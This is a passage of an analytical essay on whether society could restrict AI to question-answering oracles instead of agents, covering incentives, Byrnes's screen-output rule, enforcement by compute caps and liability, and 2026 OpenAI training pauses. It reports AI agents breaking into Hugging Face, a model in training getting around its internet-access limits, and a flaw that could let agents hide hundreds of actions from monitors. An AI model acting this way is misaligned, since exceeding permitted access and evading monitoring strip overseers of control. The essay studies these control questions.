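The ceiling makes agents less valuable while people still review and release the software. It also increases the reward for replacing those people, as Gwern argues. The same figures can therefore explain why agents haven't yet transformed companies' profits and why companies keep trying to remove human reviewers.

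Releasing more software doesn't necessarily lead to more use. The researchers looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. New apps had become more common overall since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hadn't risen in any of the four. Either many of the new apps are poor or users need time to find them, and the researchers can't tell which from the data. The study also leaves out software that businesses write for their own use, where agents may be more valuable.

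### Predictions that sell no actions

Some systems that only make predictions are very useful. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. Determining that shape in a laboratory can take months. In 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute expanded their free database to more than 200 million predicted structures. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

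AlphaFold's success supports the view that answering systems can stay competitive where the next step is slow. A biologist who looks up a protein structure in its database usually has slow work ahead, such as making the protein and testing a drug on it, so an agent that acted on the prediction immediately would save her very little time. But AlphaFold is a narrow predictor, so its success is weak evidence about whether customers would choose a general oracle over a general agent. Because the database is free, sales figures also barely reflect its value to biologists.

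### The comparison nobody can make yet

None of these figures measures how much more a customer earns when a system acts than when the same system only advises. The McKinsey survey gives separate user counts for chatbots and agents but combines the two when it reports profits. Demirer and colleagues separate suggestions from agents, but they measure software rather than earnings. He and colleagues have data on what one company spent on an agent, but not on what the extra code was worth.

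A direct test would give teams the same model but randomly assign them one of two scaffolds. One would propose each action and wait for approval, and the other would act without it. Researchers would then compare what each group earned after subtracting the cost of computation, people's time and harm from mistakes, including harm to outsiders that doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

Rare mistakes would be the hardest part to measure. The purchasing agent in the earlier example had a 1 per cent chance each year of making a £5 million blunder, which was enough to make the tool the better choice. If 50 companies used such an agent for a year, and their risks were independent, there would be about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of no blunders. The agent would then look better than the tool, and the companies would have good reason, based on their own figures, to buy more.

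## Whether a rule against agents could hold

If companies have good commercial reasons to replace tools with agents, a society that wanted only question-answering systems would need a rule against agents. Steve Byrnes argued in 2019 that such a rule is more realistic than it sounds. He accepted Gwern's claim that competition pushes people towards agents, but said that every other plan for safe AI eventually faces the same pressure.

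### Byrnes's case for stopping at oracles

If researchers learned to build an agent that avoids large side effects, somebody would be tempted to remove that restraint, because the agent would get more done without it. Byrnes expected the same temptation with any safe design, so people would eventually have to rely on an agreement not to build the more dangerous version. He thought they might as well make that agreement at the oracle stage, since oracles could already help them invent new technology and think more clearly about their decisions.

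He also thought an agreement would be easier to keep at that stage, partly for technical reasons. A rogue employee with access to a safe agent might only have to delete the code that makes it ask permission. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work. But Byrnes guessed that this barrier was "probably not that high", and said it might not exist at all, depending on how people built the oracle and controlled access to it.

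The rule would also be simple: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Outside auditors would have at least a chance of checking compliance. If the rule instead permitted "low impact" agents, the auditors would have to decide how much impact was too much.

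Byrnes claimed that his rule would be easier to enforce than the alternatives, though not that it would be easy to enforce everywhere and forever. He would have exempted narrow robots and automated systems, but wasn't sure where to draw that line. When he distanced himself from the post in 2022, he didn't specify which arguments he had given up, so we can't assume that he still supports any particular one.

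One reader of the post imagined a company that had profited from years of upgrades to its AI. If somebody told the company that the next upgrade would produce a forbidden general agent, it would insist that its AI was still narrow. Byrnes conceded that if no agreement of this kind could hold, it wouldn't matter which one was easier.

### Why owners would turn oracles into agents

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) argued that oracle AIs were unlikely to remain oracles. They expected autonomous systems to take over wherever the stakes are high, opponents are competing and decisions have to be fast. Some missile defence systems already gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. The US military also wanted to move from having people "in the loop", where a person orders each attack, to having them "on the loop", where a person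 supervises and can intervene.

The difficulty for a rule is that each side may gain by breaking it, whatever the other side does. Suppose two rival countries each choose between oracles and agents, and one country's results, on an invented scale, are these:

| | Rival keeps to oracles | Rival builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to oracles | 3 | 1 |
| Build agents | 4 | 2 |

Building agents gains a country one point in either column, so both countries build them and get 2 points each, although they could have had 3. A penalty of F points removes this incentive if inspectors catch violations with probability *q* and *q*F is greater than 1. The penalty has to exceed 10 points if inspectors catch one violation in ten, but only 1.25 if they catch eight in ten. It therefore matters that outsiders could check Byrnes's rule, but somebody still has to be able to impose the penalty.

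Some people would break the rule regardless of the penalty. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the argument that a person who is dying, or losing a war, might rationally free even a dangerous AI, because a small chance of rescue is better than almost certain death. Some designers might also free an AI because they think an advanced mind deserves freedom.

Past bans are not encouraging. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss how China withdrew from seafaring in the 1400s and Japan from firearms in the 1600s, and both countries later took them up again. The pesticide DDT and CFC refrigerants were restricted, but they had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably doesn't. Sotala and Yampolskiy found no case in which people had permanently given up a technology with as many uses as AGI.

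But Byrnes's proposal would let people keep AGI in the form of oracles, which might be a good enough substitute for agents in work such as drug development, where the next step is slow anyway. They are a much worse substitute in missile defence. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider oracles a useful stepping stone towards safe agents, but conclude that they aren't a solution on their own, because they are relatively easy to turn into agents and many people will have a reason to do so.

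### How little work the conversion takes

Language models have made part of Byrnes's barrier very low, because a scaffold like AutoGPT is easy to write and companies have since trained their models to be better at the long tasks that GPT-4 failed at.

When a company trains a model to act but sells it only as a chatbot, there is hardly any barrier to turning it into an agent. If the company had never trained the model on long tasks, somebody would have to pay for that training before the model made a good agent. A rule meant to preserve that barrier would have to cover how companies train models as well as what they sell. Even then, the barrier might be modest, since a few steps of reinforcement learning can noticeably change what a model does.

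Open-weight models are harder still to control. Their developers publish the model's weights, the internal numbers needed to run it, so anyone with suitable hardware can use it. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can look for customers who are running it as an agent and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this with copies on other people's machines, and it can't recall them.

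The number of people who have to obey the rule also grows. If N people or companies could each break it, and each does so in a given year with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If five companies each have a 1 per cent chance of breaking the rule, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent. If 10,000 people run an open model and each has a one in a thousand chance, it is over 99.99 per cent. The harm from a violation depends on the model, so many violations with weak models might matter less than one with the best model.

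Governments could forbid the release of weights for models above some level of ability. That wouldn't affect models already released, and it would hamper outside research, including safety research. LawZero, for example, plans to use open-weight models to test some of its methods for making models more honest.

### Putting the line into law

The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* uses AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence" and argues for preventing systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. A system that lacks one of the three properties can still be a tool. A highly intelligent protein predictor would be acceptable because it is narrow, and a highly intelligent general adviser might be acceptable if it had little autonomy.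 The scheme resembles LawZero's three pillars, but Aguirre wants governments to enforce it.

One way to enforce a rule against agents is to limit computation. Aguirre suggests a cap of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and another cap on how fast a system may run. Developers would have to account for the computing power they use, and security features in specialised chips would help officials check. Computation is easier to measure than autonomy, but a cap on it limits large oracles as much as large agents.

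The other main method is legal liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for the harm those systems caused, even if nobody had been careless. The purchasing agent from earlier shows how this could favour tools. It saves £90,000 a year, against £70,000 for the tool, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of making a £5 million mistake. If the loss falls on outsiders who can't claim compensation, the agent saves its buyer £20,000 a year more than the tool. If the developer has to compensate them and passes on the average cost of £50,000 a year, the tool saves the buyer £30,000 more.

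Liability deters less when the possible harm exceeds what the developer owns. A developer with only £1 million can't pay more than that, so its expected cost is £10,000 a year and the agent is again the more profitable choice. A fine or lawsuit is a poor deterrent against a disaster large enough to bankrupt any company, which is a reason to have caps as well.

Objections to earlier proposals for restricting AI also apply to a rule against agents. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Hughes's argument that a ban would move the work to other countries and that no clear line separates safe research from dangerous research. Berglas proposed restricting hardware but later decided that it couldn't be done effectively. On the other side, Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Gwern Branwen's point that advanced chips come from a few expensive factories, which would be easy to regulate and hard to build in secret.

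A fixed cap also weakens as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, after four years a developer under the cap could match a model that would have needed 16 times the cap at the start. Officials would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would affect more companies. One reader of Byrnes's post warned that unused hardware could pile up and allow very fast progress if the restrictions ended.

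The Future of Life Institute's public statement of October 2025 calls instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This would stop superhuman oracles as well as agents, so it doesn't depend on telling them apart. It would also give up the benefits that Byrnes hoped to get from oracles.

### OpenAI's pauses in tool use

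In 2026 OpenAI twice restricted its own models in roughly this way. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

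The second restriction followed an incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training got around the limits on its internet access during a search task about a person who had published a blog post. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's report. OpenAI stopped that training run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and retested its defences.

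The sentence is ambiguous, because "with tool-use" could describe all three activities or only the last. On either reading, it didn't forbid people from asking the models questions and reading the replies. For its best models, OpenAI had temporarily fallen back on something close to Byrnes's rule.

According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the date of the incident. However, OpenAI decided to pause its other work after stopping the affected run, so the wider pause may have been shorter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed with internet access barred. OpenAI had therefore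 replaced a broad rule against tools with a narrower rule against internet access.

None of these accounts includes an estimate of how much the September pause set OpenAI back. OpenAI did give up one training run, saying it would not resume training the model involved. In its August statement, it said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it monitors. But that is the overhead of letting models use tools under supervision. Doing without tools permanently could be a far greater burden, or at least OpenAI's quick return to them suggests that it thought so.

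Rivals didn't have to stop at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if people followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios noted that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. A company can absorb an 11-day delay, but a permanent restriction would be much harder to keep if its rivals ignored it.

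#### What the pauses suggest about enforcement

OpenAI owned the models and the computers and had written the rules, so this was about the easiest case for enforcement. Its August rules expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. In September the run didn't stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

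Outside checks also had limits. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

Byrnes's auditors would have a simpler job than OpenAI's monitors, because they would only have to establish what a machine can connect to. The monitors also have to interpret what a model is doing, partly from its written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that such reasoning isn't always an accurate account of a model's motives. But even a machine's connections can be hard to establish. OpenAI had wrongly believed that the model in the September incident couldn't reach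 the live internet.

### Four cases near the line

An ordinary search engine looks like a tool because it displays links and lets the user choose one, but it builds its index by sending requests to millions of websites without a person approving each one. Taken literally, Byrnes's rule would forbid that. He would exempt a search engine as a narrow system, but the exemption becomes doubtful once a general model runs the search. The owner could then have a separate, fixed program collect the pages and give the model no control over which pages that program visits. An auditor could check this arrangement, and the model would still only display results.

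A chatbot that browses is different because the model chooses which pages to request, and its requests reach other people's computers before the user sees an answer. Requesting a web address can also confirm an order or cancel a subscription. When a reader asked about an assistant like Siri that could also call an ambulance, Byrnes replied that it would be an agent and that an oracle probably wouldn't have an internet connection at all. By that standard, even Scientist AI would break the rule if its scaffold searched the live web for evidence.

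The owner could give the chatbot a stored copy of the web instead. This would be enough for a question about the French Revolution, but not for one about today's trains. OpenAI's model was working with a stored copy in September, on a task that only required finding information. The incident therefore shows that a system can take unwanted actions to answer a question, if its training and connections allow it.

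A model that writes code for a person to run fully complies with the screen rule, since its output is text. But the person may approve thousands of actions with one keystroke. Reading 2,000 lines at five seconds a line takes nearly three hours, while running them may take a second. The code could even be a scaffold that calls the model in a loop, turning it into an agent. To prevent this, the rule would also have to govern what people do with the text. Auditors would then have to watch every user, and the rule would lose much of the simplicity that made it attractive.

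The last case is an oracle whose advice people always follow. It has no tools and no internet connection, and a person makes every decision. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how this could happen with APACHE, a program that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust it, following its recommendations may become routine and challenging them may become difficult, until its recommendations in effect determine treatment. Officials who want to avoid blame also have a reason to follow a machine's advice exactly. Sotala and Yampolskiy also mention robots that point out snipers to soldiers. If the soldiers always fire where the robot points, their role in the decision is only a formality, which arming the robot would remove.

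Users who never reject anything catch none of the oracle's errors, so they carry out bad actions as often as an agent would. Inspecting the machine would not reveal this. An inspector could count how often people reject the oracle's advice, but a low count might only mean that the advice is good. A better check would be to mix in advice known to be wrong and measure how much of it people reject. Because this tests the users, an oracle could pass every technical check and still fail.
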